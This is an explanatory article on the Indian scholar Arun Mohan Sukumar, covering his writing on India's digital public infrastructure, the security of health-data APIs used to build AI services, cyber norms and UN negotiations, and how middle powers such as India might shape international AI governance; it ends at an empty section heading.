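# Arun Mohan Sukumar on India, the Global South and international AI governance

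## Who is Arun Mohan Sukumar, and what has he written about AI?

Arun Mohan Sukumar is an Indian scholar of international relations and law who teaches at Ashoka University, a private university near Delhi. He writes about technology policy, mainly how states behave toward one another in cyberspace, and AI is a smaller part of his work. General readers are most likely to know him for *Midnight's Machines* (2019), a political history of technology in India.

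In most of his writing, Sukumar asks how a large developing country can take up powerful technology, much of it invented elsewhere, and still have a say in the rules for it. India faces this problem with AI because many Indians already depend on systems that foreign companies build and foreign governments regulate. The country is OpenAI's second-largest market, with around 100 million users according to ORF Middle East, a research institute. In 2024 the Indian government approved a national AI program worth $1.25 billion over five years, which is small compared with what the leading American companies spend.

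### Career

Sukumar trained as a lawyer at NALSAR, a law university in Hyderabad. According to Founding Fuel's *Arun Mohan Sukumar*, he headed the Technology Initiative of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), India's biggest think tank, from 2015 to 2019. He was also a member of a group on rules of conduct for states and businesses in cyberspace, which India's National Security Advisor set up in 2017. The group was "multistakeholder", meaning that it included companies and outside experts as well as officials.

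He was also on a World Economic Forum council on the digital economy from 2016 to 2019. That led to an appearance on the Forum's podcast episode *A glimpse into the future of the digital economy* (2017), whose topics included how India's digital identity program works and its risks. An early Forum biography lists two roles that brought him closer to negotiations. He was an independent legal expert to the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which a limited number of states drafted norms for cyberspace. He was also a non-governmental member of India's delegation to consultations on the Tallinn Manual, a study by legal scholars of how existing international law applies to cyber operations.

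His academic posts came later. He took a master's degree and a doctorate at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy at Tufts University in the United States. He then went to Leiden University in the Netherlands, first as a postdoctoral fellow, as EU Cyber Direct's *Arun Sukumar* records, and afterwards as an assistant professor. He is now an assistant professor of international relations at Ashoka. (Leiden's website still has a staff page for him, but Ashoka University's *Arun Sukumar* puts the Leiden post in the past.)

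At the end of *The middleware dilemma of middle powers* (2023), his main text on AI, Sukumar disclosed that he volunteers with iSPIRT, a non-profit in Bengaluru that develops some of the Indian government's digital infrastructure. He added that he had no part in any work on digital health data, the chapter's subject. The chapter warns about security and includes some sharp remarks about India's own bureaucracy, so it mostly doesn't read as promotion for the infrastructure's builders.

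### The writings on AI

Ashoka and Leiden both list his publications. Two of those listed deal directly with AI: the 2023 chapter and a 2022 conference paper on software that detects cyberattacks.

*Digital public infrastructure* (DPI) means shared digital systems and technical standards, such as identity and payment systems, on which public bodies and companies build services. India's best-known examples are Aadhaar and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI). Aadhaar, in operation since 2009, links a number to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, so someone collecting subsidized food can prove who she is by pressing a finger on a reader. UPI moves money between bank accounts instantly, so a customer can pay a tea seller by scanning a code with a phone, even if they use different banks and apps.

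According to Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Middle Path Offers Lessons for Australia and New Zealand*, these systems have also shut some people out of welfare when biometrics failed, and storing identity data centrally has raised serious worries about surveillance and who is responsible for errors.

An *application programming interface* (API) is the code and specifications through which one piece of software requests data or functions from another. A weather app on a phone, for instance, sends a request to a weather service's API and displays the temperature it gets back. Sukumar gives the example of Singapore's government, which offers live weather and transport data through APIs. Much of India's public infrastructure, including UPI, also consists of APIs.

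Sukumar calls such infrastructure *middleware*, because it sits between a state's data and the services using it. In the chapter, he looks at how Brazil, India and Singapore are opening up health data, partly so that developers can build AI services. He argues that this exposes both the data and the services to attack.

The 2022 paper starts from *cyber norms*, which are agreed, mostly non-binding expectations about how states should behave in cyberspace. The UN lists 11, and South Asian Voices gives the protection of critical infrastructure and the reporting of software vulnerabilities as examples. Another is that a state should not knowingly allow its territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts. For example, if hackers working for one government rent servers in a second country and use them to shut down a hospital in a third, other states expect the second country's government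 to step in once it knows.

The difficulty is in the word "knowingly", and AI is relevant to it. Sukumar (2022), in *'Responsibility to Detect?'*, begins by noting that hardly anyone can see the whole of a modern network. A company keeps its data on a cloud provider's machines, alongside other clients' data. It may hand its traffic routing, and even its firewall, to another vendor. APIs connect these pieces and, by the figure he cites, account for 83 percent of online traffic. An intruder looks for the weakest piece, and a security tool that monitors only one of the others will miss the break-in.

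Autonomous threat detection is software that monitors all parts of a network at once with little or no human supervision. Sukumar's main example is ASTRID, a pilot project that the European Union supported. Its "data plane" gathers security logs and traffic records from across the network, and collects more from any part that looks suspicious. A "control plane" of machine learning algorithms searches those records for unusual behavior. The "management plane" then sends human administrators real-time warnings and suggested responses.

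The legal half of the argument rests on *due diligence*, a principle that the International Court of Justice set out in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships, and the court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have given warning. A state meets its duty of due diligence if it takes every reasonable step, even if harm follows. But what counts as reasonable changes with technology, as the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts international law, noted in its 2001 work on hazardous activities.

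The principle is hard to apply in cyberspace because it depends on what a government knows and when. If a government "knows" only once it has credible information that an attack is under way, it learns too late, because attackers take over machines well before they use them, and cutting those machines off in the middle of an attack may disrupt the country's own services. The alternative is to hold a government responsible for what it *should* have known, but then the victim has to prove this, and odd traffic on one part of a fragmented network is weak evidence.

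Sukumar thinks that autonomous detection would narrow this gap by flagging trouble early, and that it could indicate which country the attackers are targeting. A government with such tools would find it harder to claim ignorance, and it would owe other states a higher standard of care. In time, the duty might extend to preventing attacks as well as stopping them. He suggests that governments could require every operator on their territory to install a standard application, or connect their national incident-response teams to private detection systems so that warnings arrive automatically.

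This is a forecast about how law will develop, and it depends on several conditions. The parts of a network need a common interface for reporting, and Sukumar points to one effort at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, without predicting that it will succeed. Detection also has to be accurate, since a ministry that gets a thousand false alarms a day learns little from them. And he acknowledges that as of March 2022 states did not even agree that a due diligence rule for cyberspace exists. Still, it seems fairly safe to say that "we couldn't have known" becomes a weaker defense once detection tools are cheap and common.

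If the standard of care rises with technology, it may rise even for developing countries that can't easily afford the technology. The wording that the UN experts adopted in 2021 gives them some protection, because it covers only steps that are "appropriate, reasonably available, and feasible". But it is unclear whether a detection system is reasonably available to a state that would have to rent it from a foreign cloud company, and poorer states have good reason to want a say in deciding that.

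Both works predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The dates in the chapter's notes suggest that Sukumar was consulting sources for it in the first half of that year. He had in mind AI that reads chest scans, answers patients' questions or spots unusual network traffic. The two texts contain little of his views on how to regulate the most capable general-purpose models.

### Cyber diplomacy and the history of technology

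Most of his other work is about diplomacy over cyberspace. In *The UN GGE Failed. Is International Law in Cyberspace Doomed As Well?* (2017), published a week after the UN experts' talks collapsed, he argued that practical norms do more good than declarations of legal principle. Several pieces listed in Leiden University's *Arun Sukumar* concern India's position. A 2016 article covers India, Pakistan and armed conflict in cyberspace. "Look West or Look East?" (2021) is a handbook chapter on India "at the crossroads", and "The Specter of Chinese Interference" (2021), with Akhil Deo, examines Beijing's inroads into India's digital spaces and political activity.

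His more recent articles are less about India and more about the international system. In 2024 he wrote an article with Dennis Broeders and Monica Kello on how informal the international cybersecurity regime is, and another with Broeders alone arguing for a framework to protect the internet's global infrastructure. That year he and Arindrajit Basu also examined how China and Russia used UN cybercrime negotiations to challenge the liberal order online. In a 2025 article, he, Broeders, Kello and Lise Andersen examine how far companies act for themselves when states compete.

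How much of this applies to AI is debatable. Cyber norms mainly concern what states do to each other, while much of AI policy concerns what companies may build and sell. Sukumar's experience of UN bargaining is useful evidence about how states negotiate over a new technology, but his conclusions about cyberspace are not positions on AI.

*Midnight's Machines*, Sukumar's history of technology in India, follows the country's political debates over new and disruptive technologies since independence. The book won the 2019 Ramnath Goenka Award for non-fiction.

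### Middle powers and the Global South

Writers in this field often use two labels for countries like India. One is *middle power*, meaning a state with regional weight and some influence on international rules, but without the resources of a great power. Canada, for example, calls itself a middle power. It can't dictate terms to the United States or China, but in 2017 it published the world's first national AI strategy, and dozens of governments have since published their own. Sukumar concedes that the term has no accepted definition. He identifies middle powers partly by their tendency to work through existing institutions and seek concessions from them, whereas a more rebellious state would challenge the institutions themselves.

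The *Global South* is a loose political grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, such as Vietnam and Malawi.

The middle powers and the Global South overlap only partly. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* counts Germany, France and Japan as middle powers, though they are not in the Global South. Malawi is in the Global South but is not a middle power, while India and Brazil belong to both groups. Singapore is harder to place. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a comparison of AI governance strategies, classes it as a middle power with India and South Korea, while ORF Middle East groups it with the small, advanced economies. Sukumar isn't quite consistent about it either. He uses the plans of Brazil, Singapore and India to show how heavily "developing countries" rely on APIs, but soon afterwards calls Singapore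 small and relatively wealthy.

The difference matters because India often speaks in both capacities, and the interests behind them can differ. *Brokerage in the Black Box* argues that middle powers can gain influence over AI when great powers can't verify each other's claims about their systems, because a technically capable third country can then mediate between them or certify what they have built. India or South Korea could play that role. Malawi has few auditors or testing laboratories to offer, and would probably gain more from a forum in which every country has a vote.

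## What does India's digital public infrastructure teach about governing AI?

For decades after independence, Indian governments decided which technologies ordinary people would get, and most people got very little. In *Midnight's Machines*, Sukumar traces this habit from Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, to later governments whose officials managed everything from the nuclear program to solar stoves. The Wire's review of the book, *How Nehru's Politics Hobbled Modern India's Use of Technology for Development*, describes one of the main examples, a rural scheme that Nehru launched in 1952 partly to familiarize villagers with modern techniques. The government invested too little in tractors and synthetic fertilizer, and it judged the scheme a failure itself.

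Nehru's circle believed that most modern machines were beyond a poor country's reach, and that technology might corrupt people who had only just won their freedom. In an extract in HuffPost India, Sukumar writes that this belief became a "convenient excuse" for a state that could neither innovate nor let private companies do so. He is equally critical of Nehru's daughter, Indira Gandhi, whose government promoted cheap, small-scale "appropriate technology" in the 1970s. In a passage quoted in a mostly hostile review in the magazine Swarajya, he treats this policy as cover for a failure to industrialize.

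By contrast, a government led by the Congress party started Aadhaar, the digital identity program, and Narendra Modi signed on early, as chief minister of Gujarat. He expanded it once he was prime minister. By then technology won votes, and Modi presented himself as a technocrat.

The book explains the failures better than it explains this success. The Wire's reviewer finds the treatment of Aadhaar less sharp than the earlier chapters. Khan (2020), in *A Mechanical History of India*, praises the archival work but thinks Sukumar says too little about causes and power. The history is still useful background for AI, because digital public infrastructure (DPI) again puts the state in charge of access, this time to data.

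### The middleware dilemma

In the 2023 chapter, Sukumar writes that large developing countries struggle to train enough doctors, teachers and lawyers, and he expects some of these countries to fill the gap with AI "bots". Developers need data to build the bots, and governments hold a lot of it.

Once a government publishes a dataset, it can't take it back. If it shares the data through an API instead, it can supply only the fields a developer needs, for a stated purpose and a limited time, and can cut off access later. It can also attach conditions, such as requiring the company to offer its AI service at an affordable price. This is probably the chapter's most useful idea for AI governance, because a country that can't build a leading model may still have data that developers want, and it can set terms for using that data.

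But the same APIs give attackers a way in, which is why Sukumar calls the choice a *middleware dilemma*. Operators of a national database can't see much of what outside applications are doing when they send it requests. When an API fails, it is often unclear who has to fix it. Some "zombie" APIs keep responding to requests long after their developers have abandoned them. Designers also tend to collect whatever data they can, so a single break-in exposes more than it otherwise would.

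An attacker who gets in this way can steal the data, and removing names may not protect patients, since a rare diagnosis, an age and a small town can be enough to identify someone. He can also corrupt the model. If he labels tumor scans as healthy, software trained on them will learn to miss tumors. Or he can attack the service by flooding it with requests until it stops or by feeding it false live data.

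AI makes this worse partly because so few people are watching. A nurse who saw the same impossible blood pressure reading for forty patients in a row would probably report it, but software that advises patients directly may continue until enough of them complain.

Dependence on foreign cloud companies adds to the problem. A start-up that can't afford to train its own model can rent one from Google, Amazon or Microsoft through a machine learning API. These services need frequent updates and fresh data, so an attacker who intercepts the traffic can disguise the attack as routine maintenance. Sukumar cites critics who say that cloud companies have left their customers to bear the losses from attacks. If the companies do the same with these services, a government may struggle to respond quickly to an attack on its own infrastructure. ORF Middle East warns that in wartime, processing health data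 on a foreign-owned platform can expose it to another country's intelligence services.

### Do developers misuse these tools?

Sukumar's evidence that developers misuse rented AI comes from *Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?* by Wan, Liu and colleagues, who examined 360 open-source applications, in the versions available in August 2020, that used Google's or Amazon's services. They found at least one misuse in 69 percent of them. One application was meant to suggest recipes from a photo of the inside of a fridge. It called a service that labels the picture as a whole instead of one that lists the objects in it, so it would have missed most of the food.

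Sukumar writes that developers "routinely" called the wrong API and gives the confusion between these two image services as his example. But developers made that mistake in only five of the 57 applications that used either service. Misreading the results was more common. Google's tool for judging the emotion in a text returns one number for whether the emotion is positive or negative and another for its strength. Developers misinterpreted this output in 24 of the 62 applications that used the tool. A journaling app, for example, ignored the strength and so could offer comfort to people who weren't upset.

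Wan and colleagues measured the applications' accuracy, speed and cost, but didn't test whether anyone could break into them. The closest they came to finding a security flaw was that 206 of the applications never checked whether an input was in a form the service could accept, and so could easily crash when it wasn't.

Newer work also measures quality rather than attacks. In *MLmisFinder*, Ben Amor, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) ran an automated checker on 817 systems and found that 97 percent didn't monitor for "data drift", a gradual change in the incoming data that makes a model less accurate. A team that isn't watching for changes in its data would probably also be slow to notice tampering. There is good evidence that developers are careless with these tools, but the link from carelessness to attacks is Sukumar's own inference.

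### Singapore, Brazil and India

Sukumar compares how three countries open up health data, and he finds a different weak point in each.

Singapore runs an open data portal with more than 100 health datasets, on subjects such as cancer rates and screening results. Developers choose datasets and train their own models on them. In October 2021 the government published guidelines asking developers to restrict access to training data, disguise patients' identities where possible and plan for switching the AI off and returning to manual methods. Two weeks later it added 40 health datasets to the portal. The guidelines aren't binding, and Sukumar couldn't tell how the government would enforce them. He thinks Singapore's approach relies heavily on companies to regulate themselves. That may work in a small, wealthy country with capable regulators, but a poorer country could copy the portal without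 anyone to supervise the companies that use it.

Brazil had been building national health databases since 1993, but they didn't work together, and the country had no single identity number to connect a patient's records. Private companies wrote their own software to link the databases, some of which couldn't hide patients' identities. The government had planned to pilot a national health data network in one province, but when COVID-19 arrived, it put the network to use across the country. In July 2020 it required public and private laboratories to submit their coronavirus test results to the network.

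With the records in one place, Sukumar expects towns and local hospitals to open them to AI developers through their own APIs. He worries that a town may not test its API as carefully as a national agency would, and that a single poorly tested API could give attackers a way into national data.

India's plan for health data had layers for data, APIs, and apps for patients and doctors. The national government was to write detailed rules on consent and sharing. The plan had trouble getting started because health is constitutionally a matter for India's states and the big hospital groups didn't want to standardize their records. It gained momentum during the pandemic from the national apps for contact tracing and vaccination.

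Suppose a woman in Patna has a chest X-ray. Under the plan, the hospital would save the image and the doctor's report in a standard format under her health ID. Registries would list the recognized hospitals and doctors. A year later she sees a specialist in Delhi, whose software requests the X-ray through a "gateway" API, which sets the conditions for entering a particular healthcare network. A "consent" API brings in a data fiduciary, an organization that manages her permissions. She might agree to share only the X-ray, which would then go to Delhi.

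Next, a start-up wants thousands of X-rays to train software that detects tuberculosis. The patient's X-ray is useful because it already has standard labels. A draft policy covered when to anonymize such data, but the official blueprint did not specify what system would anonymize it or how developers would get it for training. Yet the blueprint's schedule for the fourth year included AI tools to support doctors' decisions.

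The woman's consent gives her some control over who sees the X-ray, but it doesn't stop someone from changing the label before the start-up uses it.

Sukumar's main criticism of India is about the officials in charge. They decide how to label the data and how much detail each user gets, and outsiders may not be able to see how they make those decisions. He points out that the government used executive power to force people to adopt Aadhaar and the contact-tracing app, and he criticizes the bureaucracy's "non-responsiveness" to serious security incidents. Outside researchers find many security flaws, and if officials ignore their reports, the flaws stay open. If officials won't share information after a breach, outsiders can't work out what happened to the AI services that used the data.

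### How strong is the argument?

The chapter is based on policy documents, technical plans and a few incidents. Sukumar gives no attack rates, though he cites a forecast that APIs would become the leading route for cyberattacks by 2022.

The incidents Sukumar cites don't fully support his argument either. The 2018 attack on SingHealth, a Singaporean health group, was serious, since the thieves took personal information on 1.5 million patients, including the prime minister. He also writes that Aadhaar and Conecte-SUS, the Brazilian app that gives patients their medical history, suffered "serious breaches" during the pandemic, but the headlines of the two 2021 news reports he cites say only that hackers "targeted" the data. He doesn't show that any of the three attacks came through an API or damaged an AI service.

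Sukumar presents the choice as one between opening databases and keeping them safe, but his own account of Brazil suggests that the data wasn't safe before, because private companies were already linking records from databases that didn't hide patients' identities. A well-run API that logs each request could improve on that, even if it creates new risks.

If Sukumar's volunteering for iSPIRT shows in the chapter, it is probably in his starting assumption that middle powers will build AI services on this infrastructure. He asks how to secure those services but spends little time on whether countries should build them. He mostly considers diplomatic solutions, such as joint defense and new norms.

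### What has happened since 2023

India's health data system, the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission, had issued 964 million health IDs, linked more than 1.1 billion records to them and registered over 547,000 health facilities by August 12, 2026, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2026). News On AIR's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission achieves milestone of over 100 crore health records* (2026) reports that the number of linked records had doubled in the 15 months to May, and that more than 450 public and private products had connected to the system. Sukumar was right to expect many outside software products to use the data, and someone has to keep each of them secure.

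People use the system less than these totals suggest. The figures work out to slightly more than one linked record per ID, far short of a lifelong medical history. Its best-known service lets patients register at a clinic by scanning a code. *India Hits 25 Cr OPD Registrations via ABHA Scan Service* (2026) reports that about 400,000 people a day use it at 30,800 facilities. This spares many people a queue, but registering patients doesn't produce the medical data needed to train a diagnostic model. India's health minister seems to see the gap too. In July he said that the next phase should focus on getting the most use out of the infrastructure, according to Indian Pharma Post's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission crosses 93.95 crore ABHA IDs* (2026).

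AI has meanwhile moved from the blueprint into policy. Shankar IAS Parliament, a coaching site for India's civil service exams, describes two government schemes from 2026. SAHI is a strategy that covers the ethics and governance of AI in healthcare. BODH is a platform for testing health AI and for training it by *federated learning*. Each hospital keeps its patient records, trains a copy of the model on them and sends only the resulting adjustments to the platform, which combines them into one model.

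This partly answers the question the blueprint left open. The start-up could train its tuberculosis software without ever receiving the woman's X-ray. According to the same site, records stay with the original healthcare provider and there is no central government repository, so a thief can't take everything from one place. But tampering is still possible, because a hospital with corrupted records would send back corrupted adjustments and the developer couldn't check the records. Security would also depend on thousands of hospitals and clinics, many of them small, which is close to the problem Sukumar saw in Brazil's towns.

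Nayyar (2026) also takes up the security question, arguing in *Stacking Up for Resilience* that the technical systems behind India's DPI count as critical infrastructure because a threat to them is a threat to citizens' confidence in democratic government.

### Should other countries copy it?

India has been promoting DPI abroad, including through the G20, and other governments are interested. By March 2026 it had signed cooperation agreements on DPI with 24 countries, and its instant payment system, UPI, was operating in eight countries, by the Press Information Bureau's count. Morocco built its identity system on an open-source platform from India, according to Founding Fuel's *Lessons from India's tortuous path to make tech work for the people*. Google urged the US Federal Reserve to set up a system similar to UPI.

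Supporters think the approach will spread to other countries because it consists of shared standards that each can build on in its own way. In *What is the DPI Approach?*, Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri (2023) call it "an idea whose time has come" and try to give diplomats a common language for it. iSPIRT makes its own case in *Digital Public Infrastructures* (Sharma, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2023), a report with a Spanish research center that recommends lessons from India to the rest of the world. The approach is attractive for AI because a government can decide who uses public data and on what terms without building the services itself.

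Critics, including IT for Change in *Recovering the 'Public' in India's Digital Public Infrastructure Strategy* (2025), reply that this leaves a great deal to private firms. The public also has limited influence over what the state builds. In *Stack is the New Black*, Parsheera (2024) measures India's systems against OECD principles for public services and finds gaps in how they deal with users' different needs and in public participation in decisions. For example, patients may have no say in the design of an API that carries their data, even if any developer can use it.

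The objection is stronger for AI than for payments. Mila Samdub, a critic of the Indian approach, points out in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Bangalore Ideology* that DPI is almost entirely software, with "not a lot of hardware construction going on". A payment system can run on fairly ordinary computers, but AI needs large data centers and expensive models, which consent rules don't supply. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the rise of cloud computing, led by Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as an earlier threat to India's software industry. If an Indian start-up gets its data through a public API and rents its model from one of those three companies, the government has set rules for the data but has little control over the model.

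India has even less control over services that don't need public data. Someone in Patna who asks ChatGPT about a cough doesn't use a health ID, a gateway or a consent API. That could change if people want AI assistants to read their medical records, since the companies would then have to connect to the public system and accept its conditions. For now, DPI gives India influence mainly over the AI services that developers build on it.

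## How does Sukumar think India and other middle powers can shape the rules?

At the end of the 2023 chapter, Sukumar expects that once middle powers realize how easily someone could attack their AI services, they will seek protection from stronger countries, push for new international norms on AI security, or both. He comes closest to giving advice in his closing paragraph, where he writes that middle powers should not let the discussion "be shaped solely by Great Power politics".

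### Joint defense and new norms

Joint defense appeals to countries that can't afford strong cyber forces of their own. Sukumar thinks many middle powers have put too much into visible measures, such as strategies and new agencies, which do little to deter attackers. Opening a database to outside AI services leaves these countries with even less oversight of their own networks. So even a government that usually avoids alliances might ask for help.

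His example is the Quad, which brings together the United States, Australia, India and Japan, mainly out of concern about China's military. Its members have agreed to share information about cyber threats, develop software standards and strengthen their ability to deal with attacks on critical infrastructure.

Governments could also write norms on AI security, among themselves or with companies and experts. As a model, Sukumar points to Singapore's health guidelines, under which operators should watch for data planted to mislead an AI system. He also thinks governments could encourage companies to agree on rules for securing APIs.

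Middle powers have a particular stake in shaping the rules because existing norms may not protect the AI services they are counting on. In 2015, the UN's expert group on cyberspace (the GGE) agreed that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure. Sukumar and Basu (2024) explain in *Back to the territorial state* that this norm covers only operations that amount to a use of force, have physical effects or put a system largely out of action, so it may leave out spying.

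Suppose a foreign agency breaks into a health database and relabels a few hundred chest X-rays, so that software trained on them overlooks tuberculosis. The hospitals keep running, so it is unclear whether the agency has violated the norm, at least until patients are harmed. Sukumar doesn't apply the norm to AI in this way, but a new norm might cover such tampering before it harms anyone.

Joint defense and norm-writing may conflict, though Sukumar doesn't discuss this. The US practices "persistent engagement", which includes monitoring foreign networks to disrupt attacks at their source. A strict norm against entering other countries' AI systems could restrict this practice, and India would find it awkward to promote such a norm while relying on American help to protect its own systems. China might also dismiss any proposal from a Quad member as an American one.

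They can also support each other, since standards that four countries already use are easier to offer to a fifth. India can probably manage both as long as the help stays technical, but it would be much harder if its partners expected it to take their side in UN votes.

### Why are the rules for cyberspace mostly voluntary?

States have negotiated over cybersecurity at the UN for more than two decades without agreeing on a general treaty. In *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, Sukumar, Broeders and Kello (2024) attribute the lack of a treaty to rivalry between states and the growing role of companies.

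In 1998, Russia asked the UN to regulate "information weapons". The US considered itself ahead and didn't want binding rules to limit what it could do. Western governments also suspected that Moscow wanted to restrict speech online. After repeated Russian proposals, the two sides settled for the GGE, a group whose task was merely to examine "relevant international concepts". Six such groups met between 2004 and 2021. Four produced agreed reports, but the fifth group's talks failed in 2017.

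It is a little odd that Russia and China kept attending the talks on norms, since they wanted a treaty. Sukumar and colleagues suggest that Russia cares less about the legal form of an agreement than about reducing American dominance. Russia's former lead negotiator compared norms to wine, which people judge by the drink, not the bottle. China uses such talks to win support for "cyber-sovereignty", meaning more state control over the internet.

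The norms have gained authority because diplomats write them in legal language and resist reopening them. Sukumar and colleagues expect states to comply better with a norm once it looks like an interpretation of existing law. Informal talks can also lead to a treaty. The UN's cybercrime negotiations drew heavily on the work of an expert group that began in 2011, told only to "examine options". A country that ignores the early, non-binding stage may therefore join the talks after others have settled the main terms.

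Sukumar had already written about India's position between the rival camps in his 2021 handbook chapter, "Look West or Look East?". In the 2024 article, he and his colleagues describe a "like-minded" camp led by the US and European countries, which has traditionally rejected treaties, and an "other-minded" camp led by Russia and China, which wants a treaty. Both camps try to win over "swing states" such as India, Brazil and South Africa, which belong to neither.

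A swing state can back one side on one issue and its rival on the next. In 2018, UN members voted for another GGE and also for a new working group with almost the same task. Sukumar and colleagues think many of them may have wanted to avoid upsetting either camp. But a country that switches too often can lose credibility and find it harder to form alliances. Losing credibility would probably hurt India most in joint defense, where partners have to trust it with information about their own weaknesses.

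### Who benefits from the Western and Chinese models?

Sukumar and Basu call the arrangement that emerged with the internet the "liberal cyber order." Under it, data crosses borders freely, companies and NGOs help make the rules, and governments are supposed to respect civil liberties online. They argue that this order favors the US and its allies because American companies gain access to foreign markets and Western intelligence agencies have an advantage on networks their own countries largely developed.

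Sukumar also sees problems with who gets to take part. He and his colleagues note that the GGE's small size and exclusive membership drew criticism. They warn that governments weaken their claim to be inclusive if they promote only companies and NGOs from rich countries.

To find out what China and Russia want instead, Sukumar and Basu examined public statements and six documents from the UN cybercrime talks, including drafts that show which state requested each edit. The material dates from February 2022 to September 2023. Closed meetings left no public record, so the material is better evidence of what the two countries demanded than of what they would have accepted.

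Many of the demands went well beyond cybercrime. China proposed barring states from bypassing security measures to collect data stored abroad when this breaks the other country's law. Russia wanted to stop countries from refusing to help with a prosecution on the grounds that the offense was political. Both wanted to criminalize providing an online service with the intent that others use it for offenses. Since governments would presumably judge the intent, this could threaten companies that offer secure messaging.

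Sukumar and Basu point out that Russia and China have arguably carried out cyber operations that their own proposals would outlaw. Both also rely on private hackers, which makes it easier for them to deny responsibility.

Russia and China tried to win over developing countries by appealing to their wish to make rules instead of taking them. That wish is real, and most countries in Asia and Africa never signed the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's earlier cybercrime treaty. Yet few governments openly backed their proposals. In September 2023, Tanzania, Morocco and Egypt supported Russia on limits on refusing legal help, while Brazil, Kenya, Ghana and the Philippines were among the many countries that opposed them. India doesn't appear on either side of any of the disputes that Sukumar and Basu list.

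The UN adopted the convention in December 2024. *Centring the Territorial State* (2025), a summary of a Delhi seminar by the Indian think tank CSEP, describes it as the first legally binding UN instrument on cybercrime. The chair of the talks had dropped several Russian and Chinese proposals from the September 2023 draft, but civil society groups still criticized the final text for weak human rights safeguards.

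Sukumar doesn't set out a third model in either article, so it is hard to tell which rules he would have India support.

### Companies as negotiators

Companies are among the most effective negotiators over cyberspace. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary system of export controls, restricted exports of "intrusion software". Security researchers use similar tools to find and fix flaws, so they and the companies objected to the broad wording. In 2017, governments added exemptions.

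Companies can also set standards without negotiating. Insurers at Lloyd's of London exclude state-backed cyber operations from their coverage, so they had to define what counts as one. Sukumar and colleagues think such definitions could influence governments because they determine who pays after an attack.

A company may even oppose its own government. Microsoft recommended voluntary norms in 2013, in line with American policy, but in 2017 it called for a binding "Digital Geneva Convention", which the US government didn't want. In *Digital corporate autonomy*, Broeders, Sukumar and colleagues (2025) object to theories of economic rivalry that assume companies comply with government policy. They argue that technology companies affect how Western governments make and carry out such policy.

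If so, a deal between New Delhi and Washington may not settle what Amazon or Microsoft does in India. Sukumar and his colleagues write about the digital economy in general, but their point probably applies to AI too, since these companies also sell AI services.

Sukumar names Amazon, Alibaba and Cloudflare among the providers that have begun to offer network monitoring. Companies like these may also eventually supply the automated threat detection that he expects to raise states' legal duties.

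In December 2021, Australia enacted a law that lets agencies take over cloud providers' resources during a serious attack. Sukumar notes that such powers don't help anyone spot an attack in time. They would also be of little use to a small country whose data is stored abroad.

### Does India want to write norms?

Sukumar's hopes for middle-power diplomacy depend on governments that want to write norms, but his co-author Basu doubts that India cares much about norms in cybersecurity. In *Ideological Agnosticism and Selective Engagement*, Basu (2024) describes a government that avoids ideological arguments at the UN and looks for practical results. India has voted for rival Russian and American resolutions. It accepts that international law applies to cyberspace but, unlike several other states, hasn't explained in detail how. It has put more effort into promoting a Global Cybersecurity Cooperation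 Portal, where countries could exchange information and find documents and workshops.

Basu attributes this to the limited value of voluntary norms. They are unlikely to stop attacks on Indian power grids or hospitals, so India concentrates on the Quad, bilateral agreements and joint exercises. He sees the same pragmatism in India's choice of telecom suppliers. India moved decisively to restrict Chinese vendors in its 5G trials only after a physical clash with China in the Galwan Valley in 2020.

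India behaves quite differently at the World Trade Organization, where outcomes are binding: it argues its case on digital trade, and Indian businesses try to influence its position. Basu cautions that India's approach to cyber norms may not apply in other forums. If it does apply to AI, India will probably prefer joint defense to norms unless a norm looks likely to become binding or to affect Indian companies.

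Devanny and Laudrain (2025), in *Interpreting India's Cyber Statecraft*, think India is more ambitious and wants a constructive or even leading role in discussions of responsible behavior in cyberspace, with an emphasis on sovereignty and on helping countries build their capacity. Like Basu, they place India outside the two camps, and they advise Western governments to appeal to shared interests more than shared values.

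Devanny and Laudrain's account shows that India's interest in norms may not extend to spyware. India has joined neither the American nor the British-French effort to agree on responsible use of commercial spyware. They note that it could have started its own, for example with Brazil and South Africa, but it hasn't. India has a growing spyware industry to protect. Its government has also neither confirmed nor denied using Pegasus, an Israeli product that, according to reports since 2019, was used against Indian journalists and opposition politicians.

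By the same logic, India could easily support a norm against attacking hospitals' AI systems, but would probably be much less keen on one restricting AI surveillance by its own police.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

In his work on diplomacy, Sukumar makes the comparison with AI only briefly. In the 2024 article, he and his colleagues see early signs of a similar turn toward informal rules for AI and autonomous weapons. The study they cite compares Chinese, Russian and American practices on autonomous weapons, so it is weak evidence about commercial AI.

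His conclusions probably apply better to attacks on AI services, which are cyberattacks, than to rules about the models themselves. Hackers can route an attack through servers in almost any country, so the great powers have a reason to want India's cooperation in stopping them, but they don't need India's help to train a model. A swing state's vote may therefore count for less in AI, unless the country can also offer data or customers.

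But the comparison can also make middle powers look weaker than they are. No Indian law can stop a foreign intelligence agency, but India does not need to wait for a treaty to regulate a company that sells AI to Indians. In January 2025, South Korea passed a law that sets risk-management obligations for high-impact AI systems.

*Brokerage in the Black Box*, which deals with AI directly, is more hopeful about India. It argues that India gains influence by centering the debate on development and inclusion, with slogans such as "AI for All". It also treats India's ties to both the West and the Global South as a strength. In the Quad's working group on AI, for example, India develops principles with the US, Japan and Australia and helps adapt them for countries with weaker regulators. If this is right, joint defense and norm-writing conflict less than they seem to.

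The paper makes a thinner case for India's influence than for South Korea's. In 2022, US restrictions on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment threatened factories that South Korean companies run in China. But South Korea was on course to produce over 60 percent of the world's memory chips, and it obtained waivers that let the factories keep receiving American equipment. In 2025, however, the US signaled that it might revoke the waivers.

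India has no comparable leverage over either great power in hardware. Its influence depends more on persuasion, but a government can endorse "AI for All" without changing how it treats its own AI companies.

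## How much say have developing countries had in the G20, GPAI and the AI summits?

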